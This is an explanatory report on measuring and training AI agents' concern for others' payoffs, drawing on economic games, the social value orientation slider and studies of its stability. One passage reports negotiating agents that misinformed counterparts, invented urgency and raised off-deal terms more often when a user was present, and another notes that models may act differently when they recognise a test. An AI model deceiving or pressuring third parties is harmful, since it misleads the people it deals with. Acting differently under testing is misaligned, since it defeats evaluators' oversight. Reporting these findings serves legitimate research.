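# Measuring and Training Concern for Others' Payoffs in AI Agents

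## What it means for an agent to weigh others' payoffs

An AI agent is a program, today usually a language model with tools, that carries out tasks for somebody with little supervision. Many of those tasks affect a third party, and the agent then has to decide, explicitly or implicitly, how much its user gets and how much the other side gets. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gives a small example. For a week in December 2025, Claude language models bought and sold belongings for 69 Anthropic employees, each with $100 to spend, and no human intervened once the bargaining had begun. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, with different models acting for the same people. A broken folding bike sold for $38 when the smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted for the seller, and for $65 when the larger Claude Opus 4.5 acted for the same seller and bargained with the same buyer's agent.

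The higher price moves $27 from the buyer to the seller. Haiku may have been the weaker negotiator rather than the kinder one. When Opus sold an item instead of Haiku, the item fetched $3.64 more on average, in a market where the median price was $12. We can't tell from price alone whether an agent gives weight to the other side's money or fails to hold out for more. The employees also wanted different things. One told Claude that it was important to seem nice, since the buyers would be co-workers, while another asked it to bargain hard and open low. Instructions to be aggressive had no statistically significant effect on prices after Anthropic controlled for the higher asking prices set by the sellers who gave them.

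Psychologists and economists have long faced the same problem with people, and researchers now borrow their vocabulary, their games and their tests for machines.

### Concern, spite and the dislike of gaps

An other-regarding preference is a tendency to choose as if other parties' payoffs mattered in themselves, whether the agent favours raising or lowering them. For an AI agent, the term describes only its choices, not any experience it may have. An agent that is generous only because it expects a favour in return does not meet this definition.

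Such preferences come in several forms. *Economic Games*, a guide for psychologists (Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues, 2021), presents a list that goes back to the 1970s. An agent may want to raise its own payoff, the other's payoff or the sum of the two. It may also want to shrink the gap between them, to come out ahead, or to lower the other's payoff. Spite is a preference for others to do worse, held for its own sake. It often leads to the same choice as competitiveness, the wish to come out ahead, but a competitive agent would be content to get ahead by raising its own payoff.

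Inequality aversion, the dislike of gaps between payoffs, is easy to confuse with general benevolence. Suppose an agent can either give itself and a stranger 50 points each, or take 60 and give the stranger 90. An agent that wants the largest total takes the second option, but one with a strong enough dislike of gaps takes the first, even though it leaves both with fewer points.

### The weight as an angle

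The simplest way to put concern for others into mathematics is a weighted sum:

U = cos(a) × own payoff + sin(a) × other's payoff

U is the utility, the score by which the agent ranks outcomes, and the angle a sets the relative weight of its own payoff and the other's. At 0 degrees the agent counts only its own payoff, at 45 degrees it counts both equally, and at 90 degrees it counts only the other's. Below 0 degrees the agent prefers the other to lose. Psychologists call this relative weight a person's social value orientation. Today they most often estimate the angle with the slider measure, a set of six choices about dividing points with a stranger.

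Work on AI training often uses a weight w in place of the angle:

U = (1 − w) × own payoff + w × other's payoff

The two forms agree when tan(a) = w/(1 − w), so an angle of 45 degrees corresponds to w = 0.5 and an angle of 20 degrees to w = 0.27. The values of U differ only by a positive factor, so both forms put any set of outcomes in the same order. No finite w corresponds to minus 45 degrees, where the agent cares only about its lead over the other side. The tangent is also the most points the agent will give up for the other side to gain one. At 20 degrees, this is 0.36 of a point.

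In a group, the second term of the weighted sum needs a definition. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) compares an agent's own reward with the average reward of the rest of the group. The weighted sum also cannot describe an agent that dislikes inequality enough to choose 50 points each over a split of 60 and 90, because every angle from 0 to 90 degrees favours the unequal split.

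### The standard games

Most of the evidence comes from five games. The dictator game is an elicitation task, a one-off choice in which no other party responds. The other four are strategic games, in which each party's payoff depends on what the others do. Two of these, the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, are social dilemmas, in which each party gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. The rules and the averages for human players below follow Thielmann and colleagues.

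| Game | Rules | Purely selfish play | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | One player divides a sum with a recipient, who has no say. | Give nothing | Give about 30% |
| Ultimatum | A proposer offers a share of a sum. If the responder accepts, both get their shares; if not, both get nothing. | Offer the minimum; accept anything above zero | Offer about 40%; almost always reject offers under 10% |
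| Trust | A trustor sends part of a sum to a trustee, and the experimenter usually triples it. The trustee returns as much as it likes. | Send nothing; return nothing | Send about half; return about 37% of the tripled amount |
| Public goods | Each member of a group pays into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it equally among all, whoever paid. | Pay nothing | Pay in about 40% |
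| Prisoner's dilemma | Two players choose at the same time to cooperate or defect. Defecting always pays the chooser more, yet two cooperators do better than two defectors. | Defect | About 47% cooperate, with a range from 5% to 97% across studies |

People offer more in the ultimatum game than they give in the dictator game, probably because the recipient can reject an ultimatum offer, so part of what looks like generosity is caution. Giving in the dictator game is better evidence of concern for the recipient, who cannot retaliate, but it also has more than one explanation. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, describe an economic model in which a person who gives less than the social norm feels psychological discomfort that grows with the square of the shortfall. A person who splits the money equally to follow a norm makes the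 same choice as one who cares what the recipient gets.

The norm may also depend on who is choosing. Niszczota and Antoniou asked 1,153 people in the United Kingdom to rate every way of dividing £10 in a dictator game. Half learned that a person was choosing, and half that a language model was choosing for a person. Participants judged the language model's offers less appropriate than the same offers from a human, though the most common answer did not change.

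Selfish-looking choices are just as hard to interpret. Defection in the prisoner's dilemma fits greed, competitiveness and spite equally well. Thielmann and colleagues recommend combining games to tell such motives apart. In the generosity game, players choose how much the other person receives, while their own payoff stays fixed. A player who keeps everything in the dictator game but gives as much as possible in the generosity game was greedy rather than spiteful.

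### How a fixed weight produces changing behaviour

Even an agent with a stable preference will not always act the same way. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma a lone defector gets 5 points, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each and a lone cooperator gets 0. The agent follows the weighted utility above and is certain that its partner will cooperate. By this report's own arithmetic, cooperating is then worth 3 cos(a) + 3 sin(a) and defecting is worth 5 cos(a), so cooperating is worth more when tan(a) is greater than 2/3, or at angles above 33.7 degrees.

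If the payoffs change to 6, 5, 1 and 0, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 5 cos(a) + 5 sin(a), defecting is worth 6 cos(a), and the threshold falls to a tangent of 1/5, or 11.3 degrees. An agent fixed at 20 degrees therefore defects against a cooperator in the first game and cooperates in the second, even though its concern for the partner is the same in both. Its choice changes because cooperating means giving up 2 points for the partner to gain 3 in the first game, but giving up 1 point for the partner to gain 5 in the second.

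Thielmann and colleagues describe an index of how far a prisoner's dilemma favours cooperation, which is the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection divided by the difference between the best and worst payoffs. The index is 0.40 in the first game here and 0.67 in the second, and human players also cooperate more as it rises. A tester who saw the agent at 20 degrees defect in one game and cooperate in the other would be wrong to call its values unstable. A tester could also miss a real change, because an agent whose angle fell from 80 degrees to 40 would cooperate with a cooperator in both games before and after.

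An agent's choice also depends on what it expects its partner to do. If the 20-degree agent expects its partner in the first game to defect, cooperating gives it 0 points and the partner 5, while defecting gives each of them 1. The threshold for cooperating is then only 14 degrees, so the agent cooperates if it expects its partner to defect, although it would defect if it expected its partner to cooperate. When it is unsure, it cooperates as long as it puts the chance of a cooperative partner below about one in three. This looks perverse because the weighted sum does not account for reciprocity, which Thielmann and colleagues treat separately as a concern for others that depends on what those others have done.

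Mistakes can also make a language model seem more or less concerned for others than it is. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) point out that a model may cooperate because it cares about the other player, because it expects favours in return, or because it has misjudged its opponent. It may also seem selfish because it plans too few moves ahead. They therefore estimate an agent's preferences and its decision-making faults together, using a statistical model that allows for agents that discount later rounds, look only one step ahead, repeat their last action or sometimes choose without regard to the payoffs. The estimate still depends on assumptions, including how the agent expects its partner to act, but it does not assume that every choice shows what the agent wants.

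### Two kinds of agent

Researchers study this question in two very different kinds of agent. One is the small reinforcement learner, a neural network that starts with no knowledge of its simulated world and learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. Researchers write that reward, so they can make part of it depend on what other agents earn, a technique called reward shaping. They then know exactly how much weight the reward gives to others' payoffs, but the trained agent may have learned habits that score well in its own small world and don't correspond to any particular weight elsewhere.

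The other kind of agent is the language model, which reads a description of the game and answers in words. It collects no score of its own while it plays. Its "own payoff" may be just a number in the prompt, or it may be a real user's money, as in the bike sale, in which case an agent at 0 degrees is selfish on the user's behalf. Developers train the model on a vast body of text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on example answers or by reinforcement learning. Any weight it gives to others' payoffs comes from all of this training, and researchers have to infer that weight from the model's choices. They can also try to set the weight, either with more fine-tuning or with a persona prompt, which is an instruction to adopt a certain character or set of priorities.

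### Four kinds of stability

A single generous choice is weak evidence of a preference. Taylor wrote *Measurement Research Agenda* for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with suffering caused by conflict between AI systems. The agenda says that a system has a preference for a consequence if, across a wide range of contexts, including ones unlike its training, it chooses actions that it believes will promote that consequence. An agent can meet part of this standard and fail the rest, so it helps to check separately how it behaves under repeated testing, new wording, new situations and further training.

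Stability over repeated testing, which psychologists call test-retest reliability, means that a subject gives similar answers when it takes the same test again. People may be retested months later, and much can happen to them in that time. A language model does not change between tests unless someone retrains it, so its answers differ mainly because it picks words partly at random. A high reliability score is therefore easier for a model to reach than for a person, and less informative.

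Consistent choices are harder to get from language models when the wording or layout changes. The recipient of a dictator's gift gets the same money whether the generous option is listed first or last, so an agent that cared how much the recipient got would ignore the order. Abels and colleagues cite earlier studies in which option order and presentation shifted the models' choices. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), a study of language models in the dictator game, also warns that slight changes to a prompt can significantly affect decisions. It gives models several neutral rewordings of each task under various system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. Averaging over rewordings gives a steadier estimate, and the spread between them shows how much the wording affects the model's decisions.

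Stability over situations means that a preference measured in one setting predicts choices in another, with different stakes, a different game or a different partner. The weight should stay constant, but the actions may well differ, as the example of the agent at 20 degrees shows. A small change in the setting can be enough to change how agents bargain. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations with eight language models. In some, the agent had only a written description of its user's wishes. In others, it could consult a user, played by another language model, while the game and the user's wishes stayed the same. When two agents negotiated over how to split $100, the side with a user present earned 25.9% more. The average gain over all seven games was 13.7%.

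That gain does not prove that the agents cared less about the other side, since a user who answers questions also supplies information and firmness. The gain vanished when the user sent only neutral stock messages such as "I'll leave it to you". The agents' misconduct is harder to explain by the user's information and firmness. With a user present, the agents misinformed the other side, pressed it with invented urgency or raised terms outside the deal at roughly double the rate. Pan and colleagues found that this rise persisted even when the user sent only stock messages.

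Stability under further training has no close counterpart in people. Developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, for skills and manners unrelated to sharing, and each round could weaken or reverse a concern for others that an earlier round instilled. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems, invites proposals in *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* on how robust such tendencies are to further optimisation.

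### Why researchers want to measure it

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that the problem would remain even if every agent faithfully served its user. Users' interests partly conflict, so their agents will both cooperate and compete, much as people do. How they compete depends partly on their propensities, the Cooperative AI Foundation's word for what a system tends to do, as distinct from its capabilities, or what it is able to do. In the bike sale, Haiku's low price may show a propensity to concede or a lack of bargaining skill, and only the propensity would count as concern for the buyer.

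The Cooperative AI Foundation looks for propensities that lead to mutual benefit even when some of the other agents are exploiters. It does not want the most generous agent possible, because an agent that always cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas can be exploited, and the foundation considers it unlikely that anyone would deploy such an agent in most real settings.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* expresses doubt that more rounds of the classic games will identify the relevant properties of an agent. It argues that the games are too simple to represent real interactions, that language models have probably met them in their training text, that small changes in framing affect the results, and that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The essay proposes measuring separate properties with many different tasks and finding out how each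 one affects the outcome of interactions. These properties include altruism and "positional preferences", which cover spite and the wish to end up better off than others. The essay acknowledges that if researchers define a property badly or overlook an important one, the earlier analysis may lose its value.

Spite has attracted particular attention because it weakens an agent's reasons to avoid conflict. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2023) argues that a spiteful agent minds a destructive conflict less, since it values the damage to its opponent, and finds victory more rewarding, since the opponent is left with less. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that each side loses 10 points in a conflict. Under the weighted utility, a purely self-interested agent counts this as a loss of 10. An agent at minus 20 degrees counts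 it as a loss of 6.4 of its own points, and an agent at plus 20 degrees as a loss of 13.6. An agent at minus 45 degrees counts no loss, so almost any chance of gain would justify the conflict.

Macé and colleagues concentrate on preferences because they expect an agent to protect its preferences more than other parts of its behaviour. If training could keep spite out early on, the benefit might last even if developers failed to give the system the goals they intended. They are not confident that this is possible. They also think spite is difficult to measure. People will sometimes want AI agents to punish bad behaviour, so a usable test has to distinguish an agent that retaliates to deter the next offence from one that enjoys revenge, even though the two can look exactly alike.

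In bargaining, an opponent that fears a spiteful response may offer better terms, so an AI that shares human values and is visibly free of spite could get worse deals from rivals that don't share those values. Macé and colleagues acknowledge this risk but expect the effect to be small, because rivals may not know enough about what shaped the AI's preferences, or may have committed themselves to a course of action regardless of those preferences. They also think that work against spite matters most where alignment has failed, and in that case people were not relying on the AI that gets the worse deal. They offer no experiments to support these arguments, and conclude only that reducing spite is "moderately more likely" to help than to harm.

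## How social value orientation is measured

Tests of social value orientation are elicitation tasks in which the taker divides points or money, and its expectations of the other side play no part. Kerschbamer (2015) explains why in *The geometry of distributional preferences and a non-parametric identification approach*. Beliefs about the other person's intentions, a sense of entitlement and the context can all affect a choice, so a researcher can isolate preferences over payoffs only in a neutral setting where nobody can react.

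### From the ring to the slider

The ring measure goes back to Liebrand (1984), in *The effect of social motives, communication and group size on behaviour*. Its options are points on a circle, on a graph with the participant's own payoff on the horizontal axis and the other person's payoff on the vertical axis. The circle is centred on the point where both get nothing. The participant repeatedly chooses between two neighbouring points. Liebrand, Wilke and colleagues (1986), in *Value Orientation and Conformity*, gave Dutch students 32 such pairs. In one pair, the options were $3.30 for oneself and $7.90 for the other, or $6.00 for each.

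A test taker who follows the weighted sum at angle a prefers whichever point lies closer to direction a. The researcher separately totals the payoffs the taker chose for itself and those it chose for the other. The two totals define an arrow that points roughly in direction a, and the arrow's angle is the score.

Because the circle surrounds zero, many of the choices involve losses. The 24-choice version described in *Ring Measure of Social Values* includes a choice between gaining $14.50 while the other person loses $3.90 and gaining $13.00 while the other person loses $7.00. Only someone willing to give up $1.50 to make the other person lose another $3.10 would want the second option. When Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011) gave the ring measure to students in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, only 55% of them made internally consistent choices.

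Van Lange, Otten and colleagues (1997) used a simpler test, the triple-dominance measure, in *Development of Prosocial, Individualistic, and Competitive Orientations*. They gave people nine choices among three options. In one of these choices, the prosocial option gives each side 480 points, and the individualistic option gives the respondent 540 and the other side 280. The competitive option gives the respondent 480 and the other side 80, which is the largest lead of the three. A respondent who picks the same kind of option at least six times out of nine is placed in that category.

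This test is quick, but it gives people a label rather than a score, and some people get no label. In *Wherefore art thou competitors* (Liu, Stivers and colleagues, 2024), 16.8% of 8,021 people from 31 countries and regions fell into no category. Liu and colleagues point out that someone who makes five prosocial and four individualistic choices may have a genuine mixed preference, but the rule leaves that person unclassified. The prosocial option also gives both the largest total and an equal split, so the test cannot show which of the two a person chose it for.

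### Six items and one formula

Murphy and colleagues designed the slider measure to give a continuous score from a few questions. They began with four points, each the favourite of an ideal type. With the taker's own payoff first, these are (50, 100) for the altruist, (85, 85) for the prosocial chooser, (100, 50) for the individualist and (85, 15) for the competitor. All four lie on a circle around (50, 50), at 90, 45, 0 and minus 45 degrees. Six lines connect the points in pairs. Each line is one item with nine roughly evenly spaced options, and the taker marks the option it likes best.

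| Item | Ideal types at the two ends | First option | Last option | Most equal option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prosocial to competitor | 85, 85 | 85, 15 | 85, 85 |
| 2 | Competitor to individualist | 85, 15 | 100, 50 | 100, 50 |
| 3 | Altruist to prosocial | 50, 100 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 |
| 4 | Altruist to competitor | 50, 100 | 85, 15 | 63, 68 |
| 5 | Individualist to altruist | 100, 50 | 50, 100 | 75, 75 |
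| 6 | Individualist to prosocial | 100, 50 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 |
| Mean | | 78.3, 66.7 | 81.7, 58.3 | 82.2, 74.7 |
| Angle | | 30.5° | 14.7° | 37.5° |

The score uses only the two averages:

SVO angle = arctan [(mean to other − 50) / (mean to self − 50)]

Subtracting 50 moves the origin to the centre of the circle. Without that step, the individualist's favourite point, (100, 50), would lie at 26.6 degrees instead of 0.

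The right-hand column of the table shows the answers of a test taker who wants the smallest possible gap between the two payoffs. In item 2 the other party always receives less, and (100, 50) is the least unequal option. In item 4 none of the nine options is equal, and (63, 68) comes closest. Over the six items, the test taker keeps 493 points and gives the other party 448, for averages of 82.17 and 74.67. Subtracting 50 from each leaves 32.17 and 24.67. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.767, which is the tangent of a 37.5-degree angle.

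### Why the cut-offs are uneven

Murphy and colleagues advise against reducing the angle to a category, but they supply cut-offs for researchers who need them.

| Category | Range of angles | Score of a perfectly consistent type |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | Above 57.15° | 61.39° |
| Prosocial | 22.45° to 57.15° | 37.48° for equality; 37.09° to 52.91° for the largest total |
| Individualistic | −12.04° to 22.45° | −7.82° to 7.82° |
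| Competitive | Below −12.04° | −16.26° |

Each cut-off lies halfway between the scores of neighbouring ideal types. The cut-off between individualistic and prosocial, for instance, is the midpoint of 7.82 and 37.09. Some ideal types have a range of scores because they are indifferent between the options in one item. An individualist gets 85 points whichever option it chooses in item 1, and every option in item 5 adds up to 150, so someone who cares only about the total can choose any of them.

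The ideal scores are much closer together than the points from which Murphy and colleagues started. A perfect competitor scores only minus 16 degrees, rather than minus 45, because its payoffs average 90 for itself and 38.3 for the other. In item 3 the best it can do is draw level at (85, 85), and in items 5 and 6 its largest lead is at (100, 50), which is also the individualist's choice. Murphy and colleagues say the possible scores are squashed towards the upper right of the circle, but they do not think this harms the test's validity.

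The slider angle differs from the angle in the weighted sum. By this report's arithmetic, a test taker that follows the weighted sum exactly goes to one end of every line, unless it is indifferent, and so can reach only a few scores. True angles between 0 and 22.4 degrees all produce a score of 7.82, and those between 23.2 and 45 degrees all produce 37.09. The agent at 20 degrees, which defected in one prisoner's dilemma and cooperated in another, will give up at most 0.36 of a point for the other to gain one. Items 4 and 6 require giving up 0.41 and 0.43 of a point, so the agent declines both times and scores 7.82, the same as an agent at 1 degree. Scores between these two come from test takers who choose inconsistently or whose preferences do not fit a weighted sum.

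The same coarseness hides mild spite. An agent at minus 20 degrees picks (85, 15) in item 1, which reduces the other side's payoff by 70 points and gains the agent nothing. In the other five items it chooses like an individualist. Its score is minus 7.82 degrees, which is inside the individualistic range. To reach the competitive category, it would have to prefer (85, 15) to (100, 50) in item 2, which requires a true angle below minus 23.2 degrees.

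Only items 1 and 2 of the slider measure separate competitors from individualists, whereas every triple-dominance item includes a competitive option. In Liu and colleagues' study of people, the slider therefore classed only 2.7% of participants as competitors, compared with 13.7% of those the triple-dominance measure could classify. For anyone worried about spite in AI agents, the answer to item 1 is worth reporting separately, although it cannot distinguish spite from competitiveness.

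### Scores from choosers with no preference

The formula turns any six answers into an angle, even if the answers have nothing to do with payoffs. A chooser that picks a random point on each line keeps 80 points and gives 62.5 on average, which corresponds to an angle of about 22.6 degrees, a fraction of a degree above the border between individualistic and prosocial. Single runs vary around that value with a standard deviation of about 13 degrees, so about half would be labelled individualistic and half prosocial. Very few would be labelled altruistic or competitive, because those cut-offs are both nearly 35 degrees from the random average.

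This explains why the slider classified the vast majority of random responses as cooperative (prosocial) or individualistic in tests reported in *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives* (Bakker and Dijkstra, 2021). Most real people also fall into those two categories, so a plausible distribution of scores doesn't prove that respondents paid attention.

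Like choosing at random, always choosing the option in the same position can produce a misleading score, because it involves no comparison of payoffs. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, gave the slider to eight language models and printed the options in an appendix. The items are in a different sequence there, but the options within each item are in the same order as in the table above. With that order, always choosing the first option would give a score of 30.5 degrees, which counts as prosocial, while always choosing the last would give 14.7 degrees, which counts as individualist. Position could affect language models' choices, since reversing the options shifted the scores that Saponara and colleagues measured.

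The triple-dominance measure is better at handling test takers who always pick the same letter or choose at random. The printed form, *Triple Dominance Measure of Social Value Orientation*, rotates the prosocial, individualistic and competitive options through positions A, B and C. Someone who circles A nine times therefore makes three choices of each kind and gets no label, because a label requires at least six of one kind. A random chooser reaches six only about 13% of the time.

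The slider has a different safeguard, a check for transitivity. Preferences are transitive if someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Each slider item compares two of the four ideal points, so a researcher can read an answer as a preference for the nearer end and check whether the six preferences form a ranking. The first-option chooser's preferences form a cycle instead. It prefers the altruist's point to the prosocial one, the prosocial point to the competitor's, the competitor's to the individualist's, and the individualist's to the altruist's. The last-option chooser's preferences form the same cycle in reverse.

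Random answers are harder to detect. If middle options are ignored, six comparisons between four points can come out in 64 ways, and 24 of these form a consistent ranking, so a random chooser would pass the check three times in eight. Among the students tested by Murphy and colleagues, 98% passed. Liu and colleagues found that about 10% failed in a much larger sample, and they note that most slider studies do not exclude people who fail. The check is more important in studies of language models, because a program is far more likely than a person to always favour one position.

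### What one angle leaves out

The equality-seeker in the table scores 37.48 degrees. A taker who wants the largest total, and who keeps the larger share when totals are tied, scores 37.09. Because the main score barely separates these two aims, Murphy and colleagues wrote nine optional secondary items to tell them apart. Each item's range of options includes an equal split. In one item, the options run from (100, 70), with the taker's points listed first, to (50, 100). A taker who dislikes gaps picks (81, 81), while one who wants the largest total picks (100, 70), which adds 8 points to the total but leaves a gap of 30.

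The researcher measures the average distance between the test-taker's answers and the most equal options, and between those answers and the options with the largest total payoff. Dividing the first distance by the sum of the two gives an index that runs from 0 for someone who always chooses the most equal option to 1 for someone who always maximises the total. Among 79 people who answered prosocially throughout, the average was 0.571. Maximising the total was the most common pattern, at 29%, but 54% were nearer to the equality end. Two AI agents with the same slider angle could differ in this way, and would then disagree about whether to accept a deal that helps both sides but helps one more.

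The angle also applies only to the kind of recipient in the test, usually an anonymous stranger. Ackermann, Fleiß and Murphy (2013), in *Reciprocity as an individual difference*, cite a 1966 experiment by Sawyer in which people's orientations differed greatly depending on whether the recipient was a friend, a stranger or an antagonist. In their own study, 148 people first took the full slider test with an unspecified recipient. They then divided money with people whose earlier choice they could see. Those people had chosen among the slider's four ideal points without knowing that anyone would see their choice, so they could not have been trying to win favours. Ackermann and colleagues define reciprocity as the change in a person's score between the unspecified recipient and the one whose choice they saw. On this definition, a researcher has to measure an agent at least twice to learn how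 it treats partners who have been kind or selfish.

Economists often prefer to give such influences their own terms in the utility function. Ackermann and colleagues offer this example:

U = own payoff + α × other's payoff − β × |own payoff − other's payoff|

Here α is the weight on the other's payoff and β is the strength of the agent's dislike of gaps between the two payoffs. Unlike the weighted sum, this formula can describe an agent that values the other's payoff but still chooses 50 points each over 60 for itself and 90 for the other. If α is 0.2, the agent prefers the equal split whenever β is above 0.6.

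Kerschbamer objects to building a test around any such formula, because the result is then only valid if the formula is right. The ring measure, for example, assumes a weighted sum. His alternative, the Equality Equivalence Test, uses a series of choices between an equal and an unequal split. According to *Social interaction effects*, the unequal split puts the test taker ahead in half of the choices and behind in the other half. The researcher varies how much the taker gains or gives up by choosing the unequal split, and notes when the taker switches from one split to the other. This produces two scores, one for the taker's attitude to people who have less than it does and one for its attitude to people who have more.

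Each attitude can be benevolent, neutral or malevolent, which makes nine types. An altruist is benevolent both when ahead and when behind, a spiteful person is malevolent in both positions, and an inequality-averse person is benevolent when ahead and malevolent when behind. *Acceptance or rejection of welfare migration*, an experiment on voting, sorted participants into the nine types using only ten decisions per person. In Kerschbamer's own experiment, about 95% of people were at least as benevolent when ahead as when behind. Fewer than a quarter made choices that fitted any form of inequality aversion, and fewer than 7% made choices that fitted spite.

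This test assumes that the taker's attitude changes only at the point of equality, so it can't represent a person who thinks it fair to get 20% more than others but unfair to get 30% more. In *How to elicit distributional preferences*, Krawczyk and Le Lec modified the test to examine a related assumption, that the strength of the taker's concern depends only on whether the other person is ahead or behind. They found that this assumption generally holds.

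Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2019) use a larger set of choices to estimate one weight for when a person is ahead, another for when they are behind, and two more for their response to kind and unkind treatment. In effect, the w of the weighted sum takes a different value in each situation. Murphy and colleagues kept the slider short partly because people tire of long tests. A language model can answer hundreds of items, so there is little reason to measure only a single angle.

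### What the test assumes about its taker

Murphy and colleagues paid some participants real money based on their choices. In each session, they drew four people by lottery and carried out one choice made by each, at 50 Swiss cents a point. The winners received 81.70 francs on average, and the researchers paid a randomly selected second person according to the same choice. Van Lange and colleagues told their participants only to imagine that the points had value, but Ackermann and colleagues warn that people do not always act as they say they would. Saponara and colleagues told their models that the chosen option determines the "earnings" of both participants. A language model has no obvious use for earnings, whereas a person who imagines winning money knows what money is good for.

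The recipient should also be real, or at least believable. A student in a laboratory can see that other people are taking part, but a model has only the prompt as evidence of another participant and may treat the item as a puzzle about numbers or a question about good manners.

A further assumption is that the taker does not know how the test works. Murphy and colleagues published the items, formula and cut-offs in 2011 and made the test free to use. Later papers have reprinted the items in full, so they are very probably in language models' training data. One of the prompts that Saponara and colleagues wrote for a related task mentions Murphy's test by name. A model that recognises the items might answer as it expects a prosocial person to answer, without weighing the payoffs. Researchers can test for this by changing the numbers. For example, they can triple every payoff and subtract 150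 instead of 50 in the formula. A taker that applies a constant weight to the other's payoff will then get the same angle as before.

The hardest assumption to fix is that the taker has a self that benefits from its share. A slider score measures concern for others by what the taker sacrifices. Kerschbamer formally requires that the taker always prefer more for itself when the other's payoff is held constant. If a model attaches no value to its own points, it gives up nothing by being generous, and any goodwill towards the other participant should produce the perfect altruist's score of 61.39 degrees. A model that scores 37 degrees may therefore be reproducing the compromises that people make rather than sacrificing anything itself.

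The difficulty is smaller when an agent acts for a user, as the Claude models did in Anthropic's market. The points marked "you" can then stand for the user's money, which the user values, and the angle describes how much of that money the agent would give up to benefit a stranger. This differs from the agent's own generosity, and a prompt that uses only "you" doesn't make clear which of the two the tester wants to measure.

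## How stable people's social value orientation is over months and years

Psychologists generally treat social value orientation as a lasting trait, and researchers check this by retesting the same people. Most report the correlation between the first and second scores, which is 1 if the scores fall exactly on a rising straight line when plotted against each other and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Researchers who sort people into categories report the percentage who land in the same category both times.

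### Retests within a week

Murphy and colleagues tested students in three weekly sessions. Forty-six students took the slider measure in both the second and third sessions. Their angles correlated at 0.915, and 41 (89%) stayed in the same category. The older tests were less consistent. On the triple-dominance measure, 70% of students got the same result after a week. Ring measure angles correlated at 0.599 after two weeks, and 68% of students stayed in the same category.

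Other short-interval retests of the slider have produced correlations below 0.915. *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure* (De Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra, 2022) lists several. Ackermann and Murphy found a correlation of 0.72 among 124 people who took the slider twice, about an hour apart. Höglinger and Wehrli found 0.79 among 872 people after a week. Murphy and colleagues' figure comes from only 46 students, but its 95% interval, roughly 0.85 to 0.95, still excludes both of these results.

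The lowest figure comes from an Argentine study, *Social Values Orientation Measure Scale* (2018), in which Reyna, Belaus and colleagues judged the slider's stability adequate. De Matos Fernandes and colleagues report that the study's correlation was 0.75 among 155 students who received only a fee for attending, but 0.35 among 62 whose choices earned them money. Payment alone can't explain the drop, because Murphy and colleagues also paid participants for their choices and found a higher correlation. The discrepancy matters for AI agents because a model's points are nearly always hypothetical, and most of the human figures that suggest stability also come from tests with little or no pay.

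### Three to six months

Bakker and Dijkstra retested students on three measures of social value orientation after three months. Later papers report different correlations between the two sessions. De Matos Fernandes and colleagues, who include Bakker and Dijkstra, give 0.60 among 86 students. *Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure and other psychometric measures of personality* (Frei, Wehrli and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.698 among 89. The slider put 78% of people in the same category both times, the ring measure 71% and the triple-dominance measure 67%. After a year and a half, the slider's figure was 67%, but only 27 people remained. An earlier study by Van Lange, which used the ring and triple-dominance measures, found 59% agreement over 19 months.

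De Matos Fernandes and colleagues then ran a larger study with a random subset of a representative Dutch panel. They gave 495 people the slider every month from January to June 2021, with hypothetical points. The January and June scores correlated at 0.66, the lowest correlation for any pair of months. Among the 230 people with usable answers in all six months, the intraclass correlation was 0.78, which means that roughly 78% of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between people and the rest from changes within each person.

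People's angles moved by an average of 5.0 degrees between January and February and 3.7 degrees between May and June. The standard deviations of these changes were larger than the averages, so many people hardly moved while a few moved a lot. In a typical month, about 12% of people switched categories. The most likely to switch were those near the 22.45-degree border between individualistic and prosocial, where even a small movement can change someone's category.

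### Four years

Frei and colleagues ran the longest study, recruiting 1,009 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants took the slider in November 2015 and were scheduled to repeat it after one week, six months, one year, two years and four years. The last wave, which ended in December 2019, had 397 participants. Each participant had a randomly matched anonymous partner, and the researchers paid out one randomly chosen decision at 50 cents per 100 points.

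Frei and colleagues report rank-order stability, the correlation between people's ranks rather than their angles. It was 0.79 after a week, 0.64 after two years and 0.58 after four. Between any two waves, 14% to 22% of people changed category.

Hardly anyone's values change in a week, so the one-week correlation of 0.79 probably falls short of 1 mostly because of noise. If the noise were the same in every wave, dividing the four-year correlation of 0.58 by 0.79 would correct for it, giving a correlation of about 0.73 between people's underlying orientations four years apart. Bagaini and colleagues (2025) use a more formal model to separate lasting differences from measurement error in retests of risk preferences.

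However, the noise probably differed between waves. The correlation between the last two waves, which were two years apart, was 0.78, almost as high as over the first week. How often people had taken the test and who was still taking it seem to have affected the correlation at least as much as the time between waves.

The same participants also played a dictator game and a prisoner's dilemma, reported how often they had done things such as giving money to a homeless person, and completed a ten-question version of the standard Big Five personality inventory. Because these measures were added to the study at different times, the table gives the slider's figure for each starting point.

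| Measure | First test | Correlation with the two-year wave | Correlation with the four-year wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slider | Start | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Start | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Self-reported altruistic acts | Start | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Slider | One week in | 0.68 | 0.64 |
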